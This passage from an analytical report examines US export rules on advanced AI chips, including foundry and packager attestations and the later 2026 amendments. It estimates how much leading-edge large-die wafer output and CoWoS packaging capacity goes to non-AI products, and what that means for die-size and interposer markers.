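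The association also wanted to exempt chips that a foundry makes to test its own process, sends out for packaging and then gets back. The bureau's argument is weakest for these chips, because the bureau is worried about customers who misstate what a chip can do, and these chips have no outside customer.

The objection about dummy transistors is that the rule does not say whether to count them. Designers fill empty parts of a layout with these transistors, which play no part in the circuit's operation, so that etching and polishing work evenly across the die. The bureau can defend an overestimate in the quick method, which is meant to clear only the easy cases. But the layout method is for chips near the limit, where dummies could change the result. If they added 13% to the Tomahawk 4's count, the chip would not meet the 35 billion limit for 2027.

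The last major complaint was about timing. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised, a foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the wafers to that packager. At that point the packager has only a plan and can't examine the finished chip, as the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out. It also depends on the foundry for technical details. The association asked the bureau to let foundries ship to approved packagers without the attestation.

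The bureau trusts these packagers because it has vetted them, and it expects them to report reliably once they complete the packaging. That is a good reason to ask for an attestation afterwards, but it does not explain why the packager must give one before the wafers arrive. An early attestation still has some value because it commits the packager to a design that officials could later compare with the product. Requiring a second attestation after assembly would be a better check.

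The association also wanted a packaging company's approval to cover its wholly owned subsidiaries. It noted that a business that only tests chips cannot verify the transistor count, although the rule allows testing companies to apply for the list.

### Changes and enforcement since January 2025

The bureau does not appear to have granted any of these exemptions. Its later changes concern which designers can use each route.

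The first, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), gave designers more time to apply for approval. Under the original rule, a company that met the conditions for an authorised designer would keep that status after 13 April 2026 only if it applied for approval, and then for only 180 days after applying. The extension moved the date to 31 December 2026. The bureau said this would also give it more time to process applications, and it expected the change to lead to 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day and gets no decision will lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027.

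In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to get a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 accelerator and similar chips to China, but left the presumption unchanged. One condition is that an independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' performance and memory. This test measures what a chip can do, so it avoids the problems of counting transistors, but it requires finished chips and so can't help a foundry decide whether to make them.

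The largest amendment, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It left designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips with fewer ways to rebut the presumption. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies are based.

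The most detailed account of the change is 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. It reports that these designers can no longer rely on an attestation from a foundry or packager, which leaves only the designer route. The restriction covers China, Russia and other countries of concern, and now also Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from dividing an AI chip into parts below the transistor threshold and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them. The same risk counts against a general exemption below ten billion transistors.

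A foundry must treat even a five-billion-transistor chip from an unapproved designer in Singapore as a controlled AI chip, because transistor count and the presence of HBM no longer matter for such designers. In these countries, the rule now depends almost entirely on who designed the chip. Smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the routes that have closed.

The November rule also narrowed when a chip presumed to be an AI chip needs an export licence. The law originally required a licence to send a controlled chip anywhere in the world, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls from the same week in January 2025, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce and has now formally withdrawn. Controlled chips still need a licence for the countries of concern, for the five new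 ones (except for US-owned companies there), and for certain buyers and uses elsewhere. The details could change again, because the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

There is little evidence yet of how the bureau enforces the presumption. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's review, confirms that the foundry rule was still in effect in mid-2026. It describes several large penalties up to June, including about $252 million for the equipment maker Applied Materials, but none for breaking this rule. Such cases can take years. The German company Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 over a different export rule, which dates from 2020. The absence of a reported case after seventeen months is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the attestations are.

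## How much large-die wafer output is not for AI accelerators

The die-size marker's error rate depends on what a factory's large dies are used for. No published data show this directly. The closest is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how many leading-edge wafers the biggest AI accelerator designers use.

### Epoch AI's wafer estimate

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 10% of 3 to 5 nm logic wafers in 2025, up from about 7% in 2024. Nvidia alone used 7.4%.

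TSMC doesn't publish wafer counts, but it reports how much of its wafer revenue comes from each process, so Epoch divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch assumes that TSMC makes 90% of the world's supply, so it estimates 445,000 wafers worldwide. It uses the same method for the 5 nm class, at $17,500 per wafer. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* notes that this class includes TSMC's 4 nm variants. Both classes together come to about 3.8 million wafers worldwide in 2025.

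The estimate depends on the assumed wafer price. Epoch's range for 3 nm is $17,000 to $22,000, which would put TSMC's output that quarter between 364,000 and 471,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis's own model gives 385,000, and Epoch's total for the year is only 8% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

The same method works for 2026 if the wafer price is updated. According to TSMC, 3 nm brought in 30% of wafer revenue in the second quarter. That is about $10.5 billion if wafers made up the same share of total revenue as in 2025. Zeng (2026), in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion*, reports price rises of more than 5%. At $21,000 per wafer, the revenue implies about 166,000 wafers a month, within the range of 160,000 to 175,000 given in TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). The same price gives 212,000 a month for the third quarter, which is too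 high because 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, expects capacity to reach only 180,000 by the end of the year. Adding the 15% price rise in TechNode's headline lowers the estimate to 184,000.

To find the accelerators' share, Epoch starts from estimated sales of each chip and works backwards:

wafers = chips / (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Die yields on these processes are typically 50 to 85%, and lower for larger dies. Epoch also counts Nvidia's unsold chips, including 600,000 to 700,000 H20s blocked by US export restrictions and about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. It dates the wafers ten weeks before the accelerators were sold, because fabs finish the dies well before the sale.

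A separate summary by Epoch AI gives 12% instead of 10%, mostly because it uses a smaller total. It assumes a 16-week lag, so it compares the accelerators with output from about September 2024 to August 2025, when the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million of these wafers. Both percentages imply about 400,000 wafers for accelerators.

TSMC's figures suggest that this may be too low. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue. That is roughly $21 to $23 billion of the $122 billion total. Epoch's four designers spent only $15.3 billion on logic wafers and CoWoS. If the whole difference went to wafers at $17,500 each, accelerators would have used 700,000 to 850,000 wafers altogether, or about a fifth of the total.

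Much of the difference probably has other causes. TSMC's category covers more than the four companies in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and accelerator designers may pay more than Epoch assumes. Epoch also leaves out designers such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, so some of the remaining 90% of wafers went into accelerators too.

### What fills the other 90%

Most of the remaining wafers hold small dies for phones and computers. *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Apple spent $9.7 billion on phone processors and $4.9 billion on its M-series computer processors in 2025. At Epoch's prices, that would buy 730,000 to 830,000 wafers, about twice as many as the four accelerator designers used. The basic M-series dies are only 150 to 170 mm².

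The die-size marker excludes all of these wafers, so the share of its flags that would be wrong depends on how many wafers go to accelerators and how many to other products with large dies. Epoch's 10% does not mean that nine in ten flags would be wrong.

No breakdown of wafer output by die size appears to be public. Market researchers publish wafer counts by product. Counterpoint Research's *Foundry Wafer Demand by Top 2 Foundries, Q1 2026* (2026) covers phones, AI graphics processors and PCs on processes of 10 nm and below. TechInsights' *Wafer Demand by Product Category, Wafer Size, and Technology Forecast* divides output by product, wafer size and process. Neither advertises a breakdown by die size. *Stitching enablement for anamorphic imaging* (Maslow, Wiaux and colleagues, 2020) comes closest with the remark that most applications use a chip smaller than 429 mm², half of the reticle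 limit, but it gives no percentage.

### An estimate for 2026

The estimate below covers large dies on leading-edge processes in 2026. It uses unit volumes, die areas and yields, several of which are guesses.

Epoch's figure for accelerators is 400,000 wafers in 2025. TSMC expects its accelerator revenue to grow by an average of mid-to-high 50s percent a year from 2024 to 2029. If wafers grew about that fast, accelerators would need roughly 600,000 in 2026. Not all of those wafers would hold large dies. Nvidia's current accelerators use large dies, and Nvidia accounts for 7.4 of Epoch's 10 percentage points. If half of the other designers' wafers also hold large dies, the total is about 520,000 large-die wafers, enough for 11 million accelerators with two large dies each.

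The true number could be much higher. Chiam and colleagues expected AI products to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, or 1.1 million of about 1.9 million wafers. That excludes most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use the 5 nm class, but it includes server processors and network chips for AI clusters. Chiam and colleagues also seem to allow a lot of silicon per accelerator. They calculate that a quarter of the year's 437,000 phone wafers could instead make about 700,000 Rubins, or six per wafer. If each Rubin used two 800 mm² dies and the yield were 65%, a wafer would make about 21. They may be including the other chips that go with each Rubin.

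Packaging capacity is another reason to estimate fewer than a million wafers. Epoch's CoWoS figures imply capacity for about 15 million large packages in 2026, which would need about 700,000 wafers of large dies, although this leaves out accelerators that now use EMIB instead. The table's high figure for accelerators assumes a million wafers in total, and its low figure assumes no growth since 2025.

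The unit volumes for graphics and switch chips are the working estimates from earlier sections. The other rows need new assumptions:

- **Grace and Vera.** Nvidia's share of the wafers would make about 9 million accelerators. The middle case has one million Vera processors and two million Graces. Grace's area is not public, so only half of the Graces count as large. The low case leaves Grace out. The high case includes a large-die processor for every two accelerators.
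- **Xeon 6.** The middle case assumes that Intel makes one million of its 50-core tiles. In the high case, the 44-core tile, with an estimated area of 598 mm², is also really above 600 mm².
- **Other products.** Router chips, cloud companies' own processors and the base dies of stacked processors may be large, but their areas are mostly unknown. The figures for them are an allowance.

| Large die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies, millions (low / middle / high) | Wafers, thousands (low / middle / high) |
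|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 800 mm² | 65 | 65% | 15 / 22 / 37 | 350 / 520 / 870 |
| GB202, gaming and workstation | 750 mm² | 70 | 70% | 0.94 / 1.75 / 3.4 | 19 / 36 / 70 |
| Switch chips | 800 mm² | 65 | 65% | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | 5 / 12 / 19 |
| Grace and Vera | 850 mm² | 60 | 65% | 0.5 / 2 / 4.5 | 13 / 51 / 115 |
| Xeon 6 tiles | 680 mm² | 78 | 70% | 0.3 / 1 / 4 | 5 / 18 / 73 |
| Other products | 700 mm² | 76 | 70% | 0.2 / 0.5 / 1.5 | 4 / 9 / 28 |
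| **All non-AI** | | | | | **46 / 126 / 305** |

The yields count dies sold with some blocks switched off, so they are higher than the simple defect rule gives. An error in the yields would change the share little, because it would affect accelerators and other large dies about equally.

In the middle case, about 20% of large-die wafers (126,000 of 646,000) are for products other than AI accelerators. The share would be 5% with the lowest estimate for non-AI wafers and the highest for accelerators, and 47% with the reverse. Reaching either extreme would require every estimate to be wrong in a way that moves the share in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the share is probably between a tenth and a third.

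Large dies are rare among the non-AI wafers. TSMC's second-quarter revenue implies about five million leading-edge wafers worldwide in 2026. If 600,000 go to accelerators, the 126,000 wafers of other large dies are only about 3% of the rest. The marker therefore removes most phone and computer chips from the count, and the remaining errors come from a handful of products from a few companies.

The non-AI share also varies by factory. Intel makes the Xeon tiles in its own fabs, where nearly all large leading-edge dies are likely for non-AI chips. Without the Xeon tiles, the overall non-AI share falls to about 17%.

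Including older processes makes the marker less accurate. At an 80% yield, the estimated 2.6 million large dies for image sensors would take 74,000 wafers. If Intel still makes a million Emerald Rapids processors a year, each with two large dies, those would take about 48,000 more wafers. The non-AI share would then be about 32%. The upper size limit suggested earlier would exclude the image sensors and reduce the share to 25%. These figures leave out X-ray sensors.

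### A strict and a wide count

The 20% figure comes from a strict count, which treats a switch chip or server processor as non-AI even if it can only be used in an AI cluster. TSMC uses nearly the same definition. In the *TSM Q4 2024 Earnings Call*, Wei defined AI accelerators as AI graphics processors, custom AI chips and HBM controllers for training and running models in data centres. This definition excludes switches and ordinary processors.

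HBM controllers are the logic dies at the bottom of each memory stack. They are not accelerators under the definition used here, but they are too small to affect a count of large dies. Epoch uses a standard HBM footprint of 11 by 11 mm, which gives each controller an area of about 120 mm².

A broader count also classifies chips sold for AI clusters as AI, as Chiam and colleagues do. If 80% of the large switch chips and all the Grace and Vera processors go into such clusters, this moves 61,000 wafers to the AI category and reduces the non-AI share from 20% to 10%. The two extreme combinations would give 3% and 27%. Xeons still count as non-AI, although some are also used alongside accelerators.

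Half of the strict count's false positives therefore come from chips that exist because of AI. GB202 is the largest group left in the wide count. Counting its workstation cards as AI products too would reclassify only another 5,000 wafers.

An inspector who has to register accelerators should use the strict figure, because recording a Vera processor as an accelerator is an error no matter who buys it. The wide figure is more useful to a government that wants to know how much other business a limit on AI production would disrupt. If AI clusters stopped growing, most orders for Vera and the largest switch chips would disappear too, so protecting those products from the limit would achieve little.

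### Thresholds of 400, 600 and 800 mm²

The threshold affects both kinds of error:

| Threshold | Accelerator wafers flagged | Accelerator wafers missed | Non-AI wafers flagged (strict) | Non-AI share, strict | Non-AI share, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 570,000 | 30,000 | 237,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 600 mm² | 520,000 | 80,000 | 126,000 | 20% | 10% |
| 800 mm² | 445,000 | 155,000 | 34,000 | 7% | under 1% |

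The accelerator columns are rough because Google and Amazon do not publish their die areas. The 800 mm² row assumes only Nvidia's dies are that large. The 400 mm² row assumes 5% of accelerator wafers hold only smaller dies.

Raising the threshold to 800 mm² excludes GB202 and the Xeon tiles but leaves about a quarter of accelerator wafers unflagged. The main remaining false positives are Vera and some of the switch chips. The Tomahawk 5, at about 800 mm², could fall on either side.

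Lowering the threshold to 400 mm² would add several non-AI products. Intel's 44-core tile would add the most, about 46,000 wafers if Intel makes three million tiles. Apple's largest laptop dies could add 24,000 and Nvidia's NVLink Switch chips 18,000. The rest would come from Grace CPUs and other products left out at 600 mm². The lower threshold would also include another 50,000 accelerator wafers, less than half the number of non-AI wafers it adds. At 350 mm², the RTX 5080 and 5070 Ti would add 65,000 to 90,000 more wafers and bring the strict share to over a third.

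Some accelerators escape even the lower thresholds because their designers build them from small dies:

| Accelerator | Largest die | 400 mm² | 600 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | about 370 mm² | missed | missed | missed |
| Cerebras WSE-3, by exposure pattern | about 550 mm² | flagged | missed | missed |
| Tesla D1 | 645 mm² | flagged | flagged | missed |
| AMD MI455X | about 747 mm² | flagged | flagged | missed |
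| Nvidia H100 | 814 mm² | flagged | flagged | flagged |

The MI300X is the hardest accelerator to identify by die size. Its eight compute dies, each about 115 mm² and made on a 5 nm process, sit on four 6 nm base dies of about 370 mm² each. A wafer of the compute dies looks like a wafer of phone or laptop processors. A threshold of 350 mm² would include the base dies if the count covered 6 nm wafers, but it would also include the similarly sized 6 nm input-output dies in AMD's ordinary server processors.

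A missed wafer of small dies is also enough for more accelerators than a missed wafer of large ones. At the defect rate used earlier for the H100, a wafer of MI300X compute dies yields about 490 good ones, enough for 61 accelerators. A wafer of 800 mm² dies yields enough for about 21 accelerators with two dies each. The small-die design also needs other silicon, but an inspector who knows only the number of missed wafers would badly underestimate the number of missing accelerators.

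### Which way the share is moving

AI products are taking a rapidly growing share of TSMC's 3 nm output. Counterpoint Research says phone and PC chips filled the process's capacity first, and it expects Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v8 and Amazon's Trainium 3 to keep it full. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI's share of 3 nm output will rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. 정 expects capacity to reach 210,000 wafers a month by the middle of 2027. If capacity averages 200,000 wafers a month that year, an 86% share would give AI products about 2.1 million wafers, nearly twice the 1.1 million for 2026.

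Forecasts in this market change fast. In January 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues wrote that Nvidia would pass Apple in 3 nm wafers by the fourth quarter of 2027. That is hard to reconcile with the 86% AI share that their colleagues at SemiAnalysis published two months later, which leaves at most 14% for Apple and everyone else outside AI. More recent reports confirm the shift toward AI. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit had obtained more of the 3 nm supply.

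TSMC's revenue has shifted in the same direction. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, ordinary processors and graphics chips, brought in 58% of revenue in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 its share had reached 68%, while that of phones had fallen from 29% to 21%, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call. TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, which could leave less capacity for GB202.

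Part of the change at 3 nm comes from phone chips moving to the 2 nm process. That process already brought in 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter, and Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 48% of it. AI's share of all leading-edge wafers will therefore grow more slowly than its share of 3 nm wafers. The move hardly affects large-die output because phone chips don't use large dies.

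The non-AI share of large dies would fall from 20% to 15% in the strict count and from 10% to 5% in the wide one if accelerators, and the switches and processors sold with them, doubled from the middle case and nothing else changed.

The strict share could also rise. In October, TSMC named network chips and processors for AI agents as growing sources of demand in addition to accelerators. If sales of Nvidia's large-die processors quadrupled while sales of accelerators and switches doubled, the strict share would reach about 22%. The wide share would still fall to about 5%, because the additional processors would count as AI products.

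## How much 2.5D packaging is not for AI accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 10% of leading-edge wafers in 2025 but about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. A CoWoS package made that year was therefore very likely to be an accelerator. This is less likely now, because Nvidia and AMD have started to use 2.5D packaging for server processors, and less likely still if packages from Intel and the contract packagers are included.

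### Epoch AI's estimate for 2025

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers, which are separate from the wafers that hold the processor dies. TSMC does not publish its capacity, so Epoch uses outside estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. It assumes a steady rise between the two, which implies about 644,000 wafers for all of 2025.

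As with logic wafers, it works backwards from the number of accelerators:

wafers = packages / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch calculates the number of packages per wafer by adding up the footprints of the dies and memory stacks, estimating the size of the interposer beneath them, and working out how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. It puts the yield at 95 to 99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower for the newer CoWoS-L.

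The number of wafers needed for a given number of packages now depends much more on interposer size than on yield. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's CoWoS yield has passed 98%. *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley research note by Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), assumes 14 packages per wafer for Nvidia's B300 and 8 for Rubin. At a 98% yield, a million B300s need 73,000 wafers and a million Rubins need 128,000. Interposers are still growing. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* describes a CoWoS-L interposer of 3.5 times the reticle size in production and one of 5.5 times in development.

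Epoch estimates 377,000 wafers for Nvidia, 81,000 for Google and 55,000 for AMD, which leaves about 48,000 for Amazon. The four companies' share fell from 99% in the first quarter to 83%, 86% and 84% in the next three, as TSMC added capacity. The first-quarter figure is the least reliable, because estimated demand was so close to estimated supply that demand exceeded supply in many of Epoch's simulation runs.

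A separate summary by Epoch AI gives AI accelerators' share as "over 90%" instead of 87%, and much of the difference comes from a smaller total for capacity. The summary compares accelerators sold in 2025 with the capacity available about eight weeks before each sale, which comes to 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The same 561,000 wafers of demand would be 90 to 97% of that capacity.

### What the remaining 80,000 wafers hold

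The four companies' 561,000 wafers leave about 83,000 wafers of TSMC's 2025 capacity. Epoch warns that this remainder includes other companies' accelerators, idle capacity, stock held by partners and errors in the estimate, as well as non-AI chips.

The error in the remainder could be large, because it is a small difference between two big numbers. If 10% fewer packages fit on a wafer than Epoch assumes, the accelerators would have used 623,000 wafers, leaving only 21,000. Epoch nevertheless puts the chance that the four companies needed more than the full year's supply at about zero.

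Chan and colleagues estimate CoWoS orders by customer, which helps to divide up the remainder. Their figures come from checks with Asian suppliers. The table leaves out orders that they place with other packagers:

| Customer, 2025 | Epoch AI (thousand wafers) | Chan and colleagues (thousand wafers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 377 | 390 | 13 |
| Google, or its partner Broadcom | 81 | 83 | 2 |
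| AMD, without FPGAs | 55 | 60 | 5 |
| Amazon | 48 | 65 | 17 |
| Xilinx FPGAs | not listed | 10 | 10 |
| Marvell and GUC | not listed | 17 | 17 |
| Others | not listed | 19 | 19 |
| **Total** | **561** | **644** | **83** |

The totals match closely partly by luck, since one is an estimate of capacity and the other an estimate of orders. The match also implies that no capacity was idle, though some probably was. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, reports the bank's view that AMD and Broadcom were giving up CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand, which let Nvidia convert it to CoWoS-L.

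FPGAs are the only clearly non-AI product with their own row in the table. Chan and colleagues give them a rounded 10,000 wafers in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. At about 50 interposers per wafer, that is enough for 500,000 FPGAs, the top of the range estimated earlier from revenue. Because the figure is the same every year, it may be closer to the capacity reserved for FPGAs than to the capacity they actually use.

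Switches and server processors have no separate row for 2025. Some could be in Nvidia's extra 13,000 wafers or among the "Others". SemiAnalysis' older article *AI Capacity Constraints* lists the chip arm of ZTE, a Chinese maker of network equipment, among the companies to watch for CoWoS supply. Marvell and GUC design custom chips for other companies, and many of those chips are accelerators. Amazon's extra wafers are probably accelerators too, because Epoch says it probably undercounts Amazon and Google by leaving out their unsold stock.

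Counting only the FPGAs gives 10,000 non-AI wafers. Adding all of the "Others" and Nvidia's extra wafers gives 42,000. A middle figure of 25,000 is about 4% of TSMC's capacity, so non-AI chips probably made up less than half of Epoch's remainder.

### Nvidia's Vera processor and its switches

Reports that Vera could need more than 100,000 CoWoS-R wafers seem to originate with Morgan Stanley, but the number depends on the year. For 2026, Chan and colleagues allocate 90,000 of Nvidia's 100,000 CoWoS-R wafers to Vera, enough for 2.07 million processors at 23 per wafer. For 2027, *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs With 6.75M Units* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a Morgan Stanley forecast of 5.75 million Veras, which would need 250,000 wafers at the same rate.

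Other figures fit that 2027 estimate. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts Nvidia's total for the year at 1.2 million wafers. 张 reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts 910,000 wafers for the CoWoS-L that Nvidia uses in its accelerators. That leaves 290,000 for Nvidia's other chips, enough for Vera and some switches.

The 2026 figure may be too high. Chan and colleagues expect 2.08 million Rubins this year. Each pair of Rubins needs one Vera, so they would need only 1.04 million Veras. Nvidia would have to sell the other million Veras separately or hold them in stock. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPUs Set to Outrun Intel and AMD x86 Chips* cites analysts who expect 1.2 million processors in Nvidia's financial year to January 2027, or about 52,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two thirds of the x86 server* quotes the analyst Dean McCarron's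 figure of nearly 4 million, but that includes Grace processors, which have no interposer.

The evidence that Nvidia's switches use CoWoS-S is weaker. Chan and colleagues allocate 60,000 wafers in 2026 to "Spectrum/CPX", a row that combines Nvidia's Ethernet switches with CPX, an accelerator, but they do not say which type of CoWoS it uses. They allocate 95,000 CoWoS-S wafers to Nvidia, of which the H200 accelerator takes 75,000, so at most 20,000 of the Spectrum/CPX wafers could be CoWoS-S. This limit is uncertain because the rows for each type of packaging add up to 30,000 fewer wafers than Nvidia's stated total.

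Still, the row suggests that some Spectrum chips have an interposer, even if the photonic version probably does not.

### Contract packagers and Intel

When TSMC runs short of CoWoS capacity, customers turn to contract packagers such as Amkor and ASE, which offer similar packaging. Epoch's supply figure excludes these companies. They mattered little in 2025, but Chan and colleagues expect them to handle 275,000 of 1.48 million wafers in 2026.

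About half of that work is for server processors. In the note, Amkor and ASE process 90,000 wafers of CoWoS-R for Nvidia, the same number the note allocates to Vera. ASE also processes 50,000 wafers of CoWoS-L for AMD's Venice, which supports TrendForce's account of how AMD packages that processor. The split may already have changed. Later in May, Chan, Yen and colleagues wrote in *Taiwan Computex preview* that TSMC was setting aside more CoWoS-R capacity for Vera. Amazon's Trainium accelerators also use CoWoS-R, so an inspector cannot tell from the type of interposer whether a package holds a server processor.

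Intel's EMIB is harder to include in the count because it uses no interposer wafers and Intel does not appear to publish its volume. Customers are considering it as an alternative to CoWoS. In July, TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS supply "extremely tight" when asked about EMIB (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Some accelerators may therefore already use EMIB, but most of its known volume is Intel's own server processors.

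EMIB Xeons can be compared with CoWoS by estimating how many interposer wafers they would need if Intel used interposers. The working estimate is 6 million EMIB Xeons a year. The largest Xeon 6 has about 1,800 mm² of compute tiles, and mid-range models have far less. At an assumed average of 1,500 mm² per package, about 30 would fit on a wafer, so the Xeons would need about 200,000 wafers a year.

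### An estimate for 2026

Chan and colleagues assign 1.17 million of the 1.48 million wafers to named accelerators. Vera, Venice and FPGAs account for another 150,000. The rest are the 60,000 wafers for Spectrum and CPX and about 95,000 with no named product. Most of these unnamed wafers belong to Broadcom, which could be using them for other customers' accelerators or for its own network chips.

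| Non-AI product | Low (thousand wafers) | Middle (thousand wafers) | High (thousand wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 52 | 90 | 90 |
| Venice | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| FPGAs | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Nvidia switches | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| No product named | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| **Total** | **106** | **200** | **305** |
| **Share of CoWoS and similar packaging** | **7%** | **14%** | **21%** |
| Xeons, as equivalent wafers | 150 | 200 | 300 |
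| **Share including Xeons** | **16%** | **24%** | **34%** |

In the middle case, adding Intel's Xeon processors raises the non-AI share from 14% to 24%. That case uses Morgan Stanley's figure for Vera, which is about twice the one million processors assumed in the large-die estimate. With one million Veras, the share before adding Xeons would be about 10% rather than 14%.

These are strict counts. In the wide count, with Vera and the switches as AI products, the 14% falls to about 5%.

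### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Forecasts of TSMC's monthly CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 140,000 wafers, and the later ones are mostly higher. Epoch uses 90,000 to 110,000. In March, Zeng (2026) gave a target of 125,000. In July, 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) reported that TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would exceed 130,000. TrendForce expects 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 at contract packagers.

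Within three weeks in May, Chan and colleagues raised their forecast for TSMC at the end of 2027 from 165,000 to 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives 200,000 as a minimum. Eastmoney (东方财富网) mentions hopes of 240,000 to 260,000, but AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will not reach 260,000 until 2028.

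TSMC's guidance is consistent with about 200,000 wafers a month. According to TrendForce, the company forecast average growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Chan and colleagues give a figure of 10,000 wafers a month for the end of 2022, which would reach about 190,000 by the end of 2027 if it grew 80% a year.

Full-year forecasts differ partly because some count TSMC's capacity and others count worldwide demand. TrendForce cites investors who expect TSMC to have capacity for 1.3 million wafers in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Morgan Stanley's June forecast, reported by 张, was for worldwide demand of 1.39 million wafers in 2026 and 2.69 million in 2027. The bank has also revised its 2026 forecast considerably. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reported it as only 1 million wafers.

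Non-AI use is growing in wafers, and probably in share as well:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera (thousand wafers) | about 0 | 90 | 217 to 250 |
| Venice (thousand wafers) | about 0 | 50 | 270 |
| FPGAs (thousand wafers) | 10 | 10 | 10 (assumed) |
| All CoWoS demand (thousand wafers) | 690 | 1,394 to 1,479 | 2,694 |
| Share of these three products | 1% | 10 to 11% | 18 to 20% |

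The lower Vera figure for 2027 is based on Digital Citizen's 5 million units. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley attributes AMD's growing share to demand for processors that run AI agents.

The predicted growth in wafers is safer than the predicted growth in share. If Nvidia and AMD packaged only half as many Veras and Venices in 2027 as the bank expects, the three products would still use about 70% more wafers than in 2026, but their share would stay at about 11%.

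### The chance that a flagged package is an accelerator

In the middle case for 2026, 86% of the wafers used for CoWoS and similar packaging hold accelerators. Accelerators make up a smaller share of finished packages, because a wafer holds 23 Veras or 25 Venices but about 14 accelerators on average. The note by Chan and colleagues implies 16.3 million accelerators this year. If the non-AI packages are 2.07 million Veras, 1.25 million Venices, 200,000 FPGAs and 500,000 switches and other chips, a flagged package has an 80% chance of being an accelerator.

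The chance falls quickly as the count takes in more of Intel's products:

| Packages counted | Accelerators, by wafers | Accelerators, by units |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS and similar packaging | 86% | 80% |
| Also 6 million Xeons | 76% | 62% |
| Also 6 million desktop processors and 300,000 Apple Ultra chips | 75% | 50% |
| Also 50 million laptop processors | 65% | 20% |

The last two rows are illustrations. They assume a 300 mm² silicon base for each desktop and laptop processor, and the 50 million is a guess. But they show why inspectors would need a second test if they applied the interposer marker to every packaging plant. If the second test were whether a package has HBM, about 96% of the packages that met both tests would be accelerators, even if half a million router chips and all 200,000 FPGAs had HBM.

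The the packaging plant also helps indicate whether a wafer holds accelerators. In the middle case, about 95% of the wafers on TSMC's own CoWoS lines do, compared with about half at the contract packagers. At an Intel plant that packages only Xeons, anything flagged as an accelerator would be a false positive.
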